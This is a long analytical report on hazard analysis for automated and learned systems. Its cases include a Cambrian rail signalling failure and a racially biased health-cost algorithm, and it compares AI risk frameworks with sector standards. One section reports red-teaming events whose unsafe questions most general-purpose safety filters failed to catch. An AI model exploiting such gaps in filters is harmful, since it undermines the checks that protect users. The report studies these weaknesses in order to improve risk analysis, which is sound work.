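Most of the incidents that do involve AI originated outside the railway. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which owns the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The hoax disrupted 32 services. The OECD's incident monitor lists it as an AI incident in *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), but the hazard is a false report of damage, which hoaxers could make by telephone long before image generators existed.

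Cars with learned driving software are a more serious danger to trains. Electrek (2026) reports that a train in Pennsylvania hit a Tesla in 2025 after the car turned onto the tracks in "self-driving mode", and that NBC News had documented more than 40 accounts of Teslas failing at railway crossings. Preventing such collisions is mainly the carmaker's job, but people on the train are also at risk.

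Recent rail deaths have involved conventional automation. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* mentions a person who fell onto the track at Stratford in London and was killed by a train some time later, which raised the issue of how attentive operators of automatic trains are. At Urda in Spain, a collision on 28 October 2026 killed at least 69 people after a train-control system about 30 years old failed. Controllers took over, and one of them cleared a train to restart at normal speed while another train stood ahead of it, according to ABC News' *Spain’s latest deadly train crash* (2026). *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) notes that the investigators have reached no definitive conclusions, and neither account mentions a learned system.

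The record is thin partly because railways have put few learned systems where they could cause an accident. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes wide use of AI in maintenance and customer service, but the existing safety-critical systems it covers were deterministic. Five years later, the rail software standard still doesn't favour machine learning for safety functions. Where a learned system only advises staff, a person can catch its mistakes, and separate train protection remains as a backstop.

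Advisory systems may also cause accidents that nobody attributes to them. If software that ranks track defects puts a dangerous crack near the bottom of its list and the rail breaks, the accident report may list only the broken rail as the cause. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that public reporting of rail cyber incidents is incomplete and biased towards visible disruptions, and reporting of AI incidents is probably no better. The lack of known accidents is therefore weak evidence that learned systems on railways are safe.

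### Four trains without their speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines have had no conventional lineside signals since 2011. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio. The driver sees both on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces the limit.

In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all of them on the approach to level crossings where users needed more time to see a train coming. Someone at a crossing who can see 100 metres along the track has 12 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

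RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, about 23:10 | The computer that sends permissions to trains restarts automatically |
| 23:19 | Staff authorise normal running, with all seven restrictions showing on their screen |
| 20 October, 07:17 | Passenger services begin, and the first three drivers report nothing wrong |
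| About 10:02 | The fourth train passes through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reports a fault |
| 10:11 | A technician restarts the computer, but the restrictions do not return |
| 11:51 | The technician calls the supplier for help |
| 15:50 | Normal running resumes after staff have re-entered the restrictions and a test train has confirmed them |

No accident resulted. The software triggered the restart as a safety measure because of a request for one train to use a stretch of track already allocated to another. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, so staff had a routine for them.

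### Why the screen was wrong

The radio block centre, the computer that restarted, kept temporary speed restrictions in memory that a restart erased. A second computer, the GEST server, connected the radio block centre to the signallers' terminal. It held a copy of the restrictions and was supposed to resend them after each restart.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had designed the server to SIL 2, but speed information on this system had to meet SIL 4. Ansaldo relied on a check by the signallers to make up the difference. After a restart, they had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list, then click a button to let trains run.

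This check was useful only if the screen showed what the block centre held. But one part of the server's program, the Operation thread, both sent the restrictions and processed the information that came back for the screen. When that thread stopped, the block centre received no restrictions and the screen kept showing the old ones. The button that allowed trains to run also became active when it should have stayed locked.

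Two other threads were still running and confirmed every half second that the connections to the terminal and the block centre worked, so no alarm went off. The only error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. A corrupted database probably stopped the thread, but RAIB could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

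Suppose the server fails to send the restrictions once in 1,000 restarts, and signallers overlook missing restrictions once in 100 checks. With 12 restarts a year and independent errors, trains would run without their restrictions about once in 8,300 years. If every such failure also leaves the old restrictions on the screen, signallers can't detect it however carefully they check, and trains would run without their restrictions about once in 83 years.

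### What the hazard analysis missed

Ansaldo's hazard log covered a failure to apply or display the correct temporary speed restrictions, and its engineers derived two safety requirements from this hazard. The signallers' display had to be validated, and it always had to be consistent with the data in the server and the data received from the block centre.

The engineers missed that one failure could defeat both the upload and the check, and RAIB could not establish why. EN 50129, the rail standard for safety cases, requires designers to look for single failures of this kind. The engineers could have prevented the incident fairly simply, either by giving the display its own route for data from the block centre or by adding an alarm for when the Operation thread stopped.

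The design documents never stated that the two routes had to be separate. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software from them. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know about the need for separation. The test meant to confirm the display requirement didn't check what happened if part of the software stopped, and Ansaldo couldn't produce a theoretical analysis of that failure either.

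The hazard log was therefore correct at one level but falsely reassuring at the next. An engineer reading it would have seen the hazard, a requirement to control it and a test against that requirement, and could easily have concluded that no further work was needed.

### The safety case and the independent assessor

The safety case for the server relied heavily on a similar system for a new high-speed line in eastern France. According to Ansaldo's safety report, which Network Rail countersigned, the French product met its safety requirements. But the report did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

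The French project later moved its temporary restrictions to memory that survives a restart. This was done because track maintenance staff on that line controlled the restrictions from a separate location, and would have had to check them at the signallers' request after every restart. The change also removed the unnoticed danger from the shared thread. Engineers could have made the same change in Wales, but Ansaldo considered it unnecessary because the Cambrian signallers checked the screen.

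Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, nearly exposed the problem. It had seen no evidence of a full independent assessment of the French server, so it raised an observation in its most serious category and asked for the report. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a safety case for the product, and sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. The assessor accepted this and closed the observation.

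EN 50129 provides for a generic product safety case, which shows that a reusable product meets a stated safety target. RAIB concluded that rigorous work on such a case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi told RAIB that a product safety case was impossible because the server used commercial hardware and software. That explains why the document was missing, but somebody still needed to do the analysis. RAIB may be somewhat optimistic, because a team that believed the screen was reliable could have written that belief into another document.

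RAIB thought that Network Rail, as the customer, should also have noticed the missing requirement for separate routes. Network Rail had brought in experienced contractors and set up expert review groups, but it had not asked the groups or the assessor to examine the server's detailed specifications critically. Each party could reasonably think that another had checked the server, but none had checked this part of it.

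### Whether a general question would have worked

A cross-sector analyst with no railway experience might have asked what happens to stored data after a restart. Ansaldo already had an answer, which was that the block centre lost the restrictions, the server sent them again, and a signaller checked the screen. The analyst would probably have recorded this answer and missed the problem.

After the Rail Accident Investigation Branch published its report, the rail regulator asked other railways to respond, including HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) records that HS1 asked whether its own system kept temporary speed restrictions after a restart and whether its display could be wrong afterwards. HS1 traced where each computer got its data and concluded that the interlocking (the equipment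 that prevents conflicting routes) kept the restrictions and updated the display after a restart.

HS1's second question requires no knowledge of railways, and someone could have asked it in 2010, but HS1 asked it after reading about this failure. Before 2017, Ansaldo's engineers might well have answered that the display was always consistent with the block centre, because their requirements called for this. The analyst would then have had to ask whether anything could stop the upload and make the display wrong at the same time. This is the usual question about independence in a fault tree, and EN 50129 already included it.

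The case is therefore evidence against rail practice, but it gives little support to the idea that a generic framework would have done better. The grades below treat the server as if it were a learned system, because the cross-sector texts apply only to AI. The first hazard is that the restrictions are missing after a restart, and the second is that the screen shows them as in place.

| Text | Missing restrictions | False display | Reason |
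|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Contained | Contained | Risks to safety include both |
| prEN 18228, free text | Contained | Contained | Trusting the screen is intended use, and nothing leads to a restart |
| NIST framework | Contained | Prompted | MAP 2.2 covers how people oversee outputs, so the team has to ask what the signallers see |
| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Contained | Contained | "Hardware" and "level of automation" are too broad |
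| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Contained | Contained | The report covers backup functions, once someone has found the hazard |
| European rail texts, as RAIB quotes them | Named | Prompted | The train-control specification covers data that fails to reach the train, and EN 50129 covers single failures |

The rail texts get the best grades even though the people using them missed the problem. In an earlier letter with the same title, Stewart (2023) describes a new British standard for buyers of such software and notes that it mostly collects practices that should already have been in use. The industry also built a library of case studies on software failures, mostly from outside rail. That seems a better use of cross-sector knowledge than a general list of risk categories, because each case shows engineers exactly how a plausible design went wrong.

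### How far the lesson applies to learned systems

Machine-learning systems can also have a check that shares a weakness with the thing it checks. Suppose a remote supervisor watches over a driverless train through the same camera that its obstacle detector uses. If the picture freezes on an empty track, the detector reports no obstacle and the supervisor agrees. A signal confirming that the camera is connected wouldn't help, just as the half-second messages didn't help at Machynlleth.

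Relying on evidence from another project is also at least as risky with learned software as with conventional software. Simon French, then Britain's Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement published by RAIB that the industry often connects "black boxes" whose failure modes are hard to understand, especially when they come from another application. The Cambrian server's program at least did the same thing in France and Wales when it received the same data, but an obstacle detector trained on a French high-speed line could perform much worse on a Welsh coastal line with sheep beside the track.

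A driverless train would also lack the person who discovered this failure. Drivers are not a very dependable safeguard, since three had said nothing, but the fourth noticed that something was wrong even though no alarm had sounded.

The comparison is much weaker for repair. Engineers in a laboratory could reproduce the Cambrian failure by stopping one thread. The permanent fix, which Network Rail has used since May 2022 according to Stewart, stores the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. When a learned detector misses one obstacle in 50, there may be no single fault to find, and retraining it on the missed cases may create new errors elsewhere.

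The signallers also had a printed list of the correct restrictions, so their check would have worked if the display had had its own data route. No such list can be made in advance for the people and fallen trees that a train will meet.

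## The health-cost algorithm that ranked Black patients too low

A learned system can work well on average and still put one group at a disadvantage. The best-known medical example is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score from the software.

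### The programme and its score

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctors. Because places are expensive, health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. The software in the study came from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's costs the following year. Race was not an input. Health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care a patient needed.

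At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The software prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, comparing the health of those with the same scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

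To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In this simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rise to predicting illness instead of cost. That overstates what a new target could achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The researchers who ran the simulation also trained new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the models predicted cost and 26.7% when they predicted chronic conditions, so changing the target would still have nearly doubled the share.

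### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat in people who can easily get to a doctor, and $2,000 in people who can't, because they miss some appointments. The software predicts everyone's costs perfectly, and the programme has two places.

| Patient | Access to care | Conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by illness |
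|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 5 | $15,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Easy | 4 | $12,000 | Yes | No |
| C | Poor | 5 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| D | Poor | 3 | $6,000 | No | No |

Patient C is sicker than patient B, but B gets the place. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a more accurate model wouldn't help because the predictions are already perfect. A patient with poor access to care would need six conditions to get the same score as B, who has four.

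The real data follow the same pattern. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients. Among patients with the same score, costs were about equal. In the top 5% of scores, for example, care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked the predictions by race would have found them equally accurate for both groups.

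All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

### What counts as harm

The way a standard defines harm limits which hazards its analysts look for. The definitions differ considerably:

| Text | What counts |
|---|---|
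| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Physical injury or damage to people's health |
| ISO 14971 | Injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment |
| UL 4600 | Any substantial loss, from damaged property to injured animals or people |
| AI Act and prEN 18228 | Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Effects on an organisation's objectives |

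ISO 26262 does not cover damage to property, even to the car itself, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out. ISO 21448 adopted the same definition of harm. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition of ISO 14971, defines harm more broadly and no longer limits injury to physical injury.

The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but doesn't define harm. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written while the law was still a proposal, suggested interpreting harm as any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), health in the Act includes psychological and public health.

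An analyst using ISO 26262's definitions would have had no reason to list the problem with Optum's software as a hazard, because nothing malfunctioned and the software injured nobody directly. The standard is for cars, not hospital software, but cars can also affect some groups more than others. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district has some of the city's highest numbers of emergency calls, which probably explains much of the concentration. Its residents still bear more of the risk, but an analyst who rates each hazard for a single car wouldn't notice this.

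ISO 14971 covers more of the problem. It counts damage to health as harm, which includes a stroke that a patient may have because they were left out of the programme and nobody controlled their blood pressure. But its definition of harm doesn't include unequal treatment in itself. Suppose two versions of the software each overlook 100 patients a year who should be in the programme, and two of those patients have a preventable stroke. In one version 12 of the 100 are Black, which is about their share of all patients, while in the other 60 are. Both versions get the same risk estimate under ISO 14971 because the probability and severity of harm are the same. Under the AI Act, the second version also raises a question of discrimination.

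The medical standard gives fairness some attention. Its introduction says that people may perceive a risk differently if it is "directed at a vulnerable group within society", but this matters only when someone judges a risk that the analyst has already found.

Under a definition of risk based on objectives, a health system that wanted to control spending could even count the software as a success, because it predicted spending accurately. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reports the criticism that ISO and IEC's documents focus on risks to organisations and miss the effects on individuals. But ISO/IEC 23894 lists fairness as an objective, so a careful team would still have had a reason to look further.

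### Why a question about bias was not enough

A broad definition of harm lets analysts record this hazard but doesn't help them find it. An outsider who checked Optum's software for racial bias before 2019 could reasonably have concluded that it was fair, or even that it favoured Black patients. Race wasn't an input, and the cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Black patients' average score was slightly higher than white patients' (52nd percentile compared with 50th), as was their average cost ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

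To find the problem, the outsider had to compare patients who were equally ill. Knowing that spending depends on access to care is a good reason to make that comparison, and health-services researchers had known this for decades. Escarce and Puffer (1997), in *Black-White Differences in the Use of Medical Care by the Elderly*, analysed a 1987 survey of older Americans. Average spending on Black and white people did not differ significantly. After adjusting for health, however, the researchers found that 95% of white people had some medical spending, compared with 85% of Black people, and that among those with any spending, it was 11.5% higher for white people. The 11.5% difference was no longer significant after they also adjusted for factors such as income, education and insurance, which suggests that those factors explain much of it.

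This case is a strong argument for sector knowledge, although the health sector had that knowledge and still used cost as the prediction target. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. The people who knew about the spending gap probably did not choose the target. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a prediction of cost, and that compliance teams may not have known how to test for it.

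The prompt on construct validation in NIST's general framework could have led the team to ask a health-services researcher whether cost measures need, and the researcher could have answered in a few minutes. The team could also have checked the answer without hospital records. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained on a public national survey.

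The grades below distinguish the general hazard that a system works less well for one group from the specific hazard that a cost score understates the needs of people with poor access to care.

| Text | Unequal performance | Cost used for need | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Prompted | Contained | Fundamental rights and vulnerable groups lead to discrimination, but not to the target |
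| prEN 18228, free text | Prompted | Contained | The draft also covers fundamental rights |
| NIST framework | Prompted | Prompted | MAP 2.3 covers representative data and construct validation |
| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Prompted | Contained | Fairness is one of the listed objectives |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Absent | Absent | The report deals with safety functions, and this software has none |
| ISO 26262, HARA | Absent | Absent | Neither hazard needs a malfunction |
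| ISO 14971 | Contained | Contained | Missed care damages health, but nothing leads to differences between groups |
| ISO/TS 24971-2, free text | Named | Prompted | The guide lists bias, and the team has to know what the data mean |

The cross-sector texts address this problem better than the older sector standards, mainly because their writers were thinking about discrimination. The 2026 medical guide addresses it best, but it came out seven years after the study.

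### What the developer and regulators did

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. This largely answers the objection that the study covered only one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a future version.

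*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes later advice from Obermeyer's team to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts rather than on its inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies this advice. If developers have only a stand-in for illness to train on, such as cost, leaving out some inputs can make the selection of patients both more accurate and fairer, because an input such as past spending may help predict future spending without helping much to predict illness.

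On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They called the results "unlawful in New York" and told the company to stop using the software or show that it didn't discriminate. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. The letter doesn't settle the question, because it opened an investigation and was not a ruling.

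UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports. That was true, but it didn't answer the criticism. The company also said that doctors' knowledge of their patients was the most important part of the selection. The study gives this defence little support, because Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

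New York's insurance regulator later told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. If a test shows a disproportionate effect on one group, they must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The rule is sensible, but it covers underwriting and pricing, not the choice of patients for extra care.

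### Evidence on medical devices since then

Medical-device guidance now lists bias as a hazard, but published tests rarely show whether a device works equally well for different groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for groups defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

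An average detection rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a product finds 84% of cases overall, and women make up 47% of patients with the disease. If all the missed cases were in women, the product would miss 16 of every 47 women with the disease, finding only 66% of their cases. It could also miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of cases and still find 84% overall. These are the worst possible results, not findings about real products, but a study that reports only the average can't rule them out.

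FDA documents show some progress. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic information for 4.5% of 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found information on sex or race for 46% of 168 devices authorised in 2024, but information on race or ethnicity for only 15.5%. The two studies may have counted differently, and manufacturers may have tested more than they published. Demographic information also doesn't show how well a device worked for each group.

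*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* found several imaging systems that performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. Reporting more results by group would help find such differences, but only if the tests measure the right outcome. For example, Optum's software would have passed a test that compared predicted costs with actual costs for each race.

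## Tests of general AI safety lists against expert lists

All the grades so far rely on hindsight. Directly comparing the hazards that two groups find in the same system would avoid this. Few researchers have made such comparisons for machine-learning systems, and the most relevant one comes from finance.

### Safety filters in financial services

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose safety filters against a list of risks written for finance. A safety filter is a model that flags a user's question or an AI system's answer if it seems unsafe.

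The researchers, who work at the financial data company Bloomberg, built their list from existing general lists and from the rules that bind firms that invest for clients, firms that arrange trades, and firms that sell technology to both. The list has 12 categories, plus two open ones for local law and the particular product. Some of the 12, such as offensive language, also appear on general lists. Others, such as investment advice and the sharing of inside information, come from financial rules.

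The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of the 10,400 questions unsafe. Finance specialists also wrote 649 ordinary questions that no filter should flag. The researchers ran each filter with its original categories, then again with the financial categories added to its instructions.

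| Filter | Unsafe questions caught, original categories | Unsafe questions caught, financial categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, financial categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 33% |

The filters did even worse on the systems' answers, where the best result was 25%. ShieldGemma's 35% is also useless in practice, because the filter would block a third of normal work.

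A missing category explains only part of these misses, because the filters also missed most questions about violence, weapons and self-harm, which they were built to catch. Llama Guard 3 uses a general list that covers financial advice (rated "named" on the coverage scale), but with its original categories it caught only 32% of requests for such advice, compared with 26% of the questions about violence and similar topics. ShieldGemma is better evidence that the list matters, because it caught none of the requests for financial advice before its instructions described them and 73% afterwards.

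The design also favours the financial list, because the red-teamers trained on it and the annotators used it as the answer key. A general list could at best match it. The financial list covers only dangers visible in a single text. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the risk of many firms relying on the same model and destabilising the market together.

The study is therefore good evidence against using these filters unchanged in a bank, but it provides little evidence about risk frameworks, which guide a team's search for hazards rather than sort sentences as filters do. The researchers recommend starting with NIST's framework and adapting it with people who know the field, which is roughly how they made their own list.

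### STPA and FMEA on the same system

Comparisons of hazard-analysis methods bear more directly on the question, because in them people search for the hazards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. One analyst used FMEA and found 21 hazards, and another used STPA and found 22. The paper counts 30 distinct hazards, of which 13 were on both lists, eight only on the FMEA list and nine only on the STPA list. However, its detailed mapping leaves 11 STPA hazards without a counterpart, because two broad STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

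Only STPA found that the car might brake unnecessarily, while only FMEA found failures in switching between automatic and manual braking and the possibility of an attacker posing as a sensor. Neither found a hazard from human error. The researchers suggest that the system involves little human input, but a driver who gets used to the automatic braking may well pay less attention to the road.

Each method had only one analyst, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from the methods and how much from the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst was a researcher with about five years. The result still contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports that a comparison of four methods on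 automatic braking also found strengths and weaknesses in each.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven. Each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three different systems: a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%.

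These percentages add up to 100, so the researchers probably counted a requirement again whenever a second technique produced it. If so, the figures show how much each technique produced, not how much the lists overlapped. STPA took 116 minutes and FMEA took 94, so STPA yielded about 36% more requirements in 23% more time. Nobody checked the requirements against real accidents, but the train-door task is still about the closest thing rail has to a controlled comparison.

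None of these studies presents its system as a learned one. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a learned system, a text-to-image model used by artists. Their analyses covered preparing the training data, combining the model with other models, and using it. Before starting, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

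Both methods found social and ethical hazards as well as functional ones, although neither was designed to do so. The result supports the view that analysts can find new kinds of harm with an old safety method if they talk to the people affected. The analyses can't show which method finds more, because the same person led all six and could have carried ideas from one to the next.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version that also covers the development process and the finer functions of the learned component. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. An analyst who examines more commands will list more hazards, so a useful comparison would give analysts the same number of hours with each version.

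### Clinicians and medical chatbots

Medicine has several large red-teaming studies, but they lack the comparison that matters here.

- *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop with 46 participants in 12 groups, each with at least one clinician. The groups found misread images, invented facts and overly optimistic prognoses.
- In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals worked in teams and wrote 376 prompts. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate.
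- The physician-led study *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

The workshop's organisers argue that clinicians find faults that developers may not recognise. This is very plausible for a prognosis, since an engineer can't tell that a survival estimate is too hopeful. But every group included a clinician, so the workshop couldn't test the claim. Finding other faults may not require medical training, and a patient who asks vague or mistaken questions might expose some that doctors never trigger.

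The missing test would take few resources. Organisers could leave clinicians out of half the groups, then have doctors judge all the responses without knowing which group produced each one.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

If general frameworks lack sector knowledge, a language model might supply it. The largest test of this so far is in car engineering. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with certified safety engineers, using 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs and reserving 1,000 of them for the test. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car drives forward or delivers torque when it shouldn't.

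Each model received the malfunction, a driving scenario and three worked examples. It then described the hazardous event, named the people at risk and rated severity, exposure and controllability. Another language model scored the descriptions against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best average score for the hazardous event was only 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues say the models often wrote plausible descriptions but left out details such as slippery roads and bends. Some of the marking may be harsh. In one published example, the engineers described the car as going downhill and the model didn't, but there is no slope in the scenario as printed.

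The models' ratings were poor. On a measure that weights rare and common safety levels equally, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the ASIL. A few simple rules about speeds, road types and nearby road users scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Some of the models' ratings were too high and others too low. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated this easy to control and assigned ASIL B, while the model rated it nearly uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D.

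More dangerously, the models gave no ASIL to 15% of the cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C, and to 41% when the prompt told the models to reason step by step first. A similar bias appears in cybersecurity, where *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models followed the experts' general pattern but consistently rated risks lower.

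*SAFARI* tests how well models elaborate hazards more than how well they find them, because the models are given the malfunction. Studies of whole drafts are more relevant, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands in an STPA drafted by ChatGPT-4. In a third, only 19% to 37% of HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. These figures measure how much of a draft is wrong or useless, but they don't identify the hazards it omits.

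Siddique mainly argues that a draft can make the engineer's own search worse. An engineer who starts from a draft tends to adopt its categories, spend time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it doesn't contain. Managers may also allow less time because the draft took minutes, and in Siddique's theory these effects multiply.

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work independently and then combine their lists, they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. Now suppose the engineer reads the model's draft first, and three of the effects each reduce by a quarter the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the draft missed. That chance falls from 70% to about 30%, and together they find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, which is less than the engineer would have found alone.

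The size of these effects in safety work is unknown, and Siddique estimates rather than measures the share of time spent on checking. In a related field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Even if the effects are small, it is sensible for engineers to write their own list before they see the model's, because doing so takes little effort.

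### Risk cards from the literature

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at IBM that gives a model access to published evidence. The system takes a description of a planned use and one of 24 categories from a general list of AI risks compiled at MIT. It forms a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice commands for cars", and splits it into smaller claims about parts of the use. It then searches the web and sorts the results into supporting and contradicting evidence. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, it puts the risk on a card with its sources.

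The researchers turned 200 records from the public AI Incident Database into descriptions of uses in which nothing had yet gone wrong. They added 120 pairs of uses and supposedly irrelevant risks that ChatGPT invented. *LITMUS* recognised 196 of the 200 real risks but also accepted 33 of the 120 false ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed risks with false alarms, was 0.91. An ordinary language model without the search scored 0.92, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.77.

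The search helped more with sources. *LITMUS* takes its citations from real search results, while fewer than one in five of the 75 citations the researchers checked from the ordinary model had the right author, year, venue and link. *LITMUS* was also less likely to answer yes regardless of the claim. When the researchers reversed the claim to "is not a risk", its false alarms fell to 11, while the ordinary model's rose from 32 to 55. However, the number of real risks *LITMUS* missed rose from four to 23.

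There are two reasons to doubt that the system would have anticipated these incidents. It searched today's web, which may contain reports of them or discussions they prompted. The categories are also very broad. "Insufficient capability or robustness" is correct for the Cruise crash, but it would not help an engineer think of a person under the car.

One of the misses involved the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. Given an anonymous description of such software, *LITMUS* found papers about accurate price models and concluded that poor performance was not a relevant risk. Researchers publish models that work, so a literature search can make a risky use look safe. Tirupathi and colleagues also acknowledge that the system will find little or no support for a hazard nobody has documented, and they recommend using it alongside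 experts.

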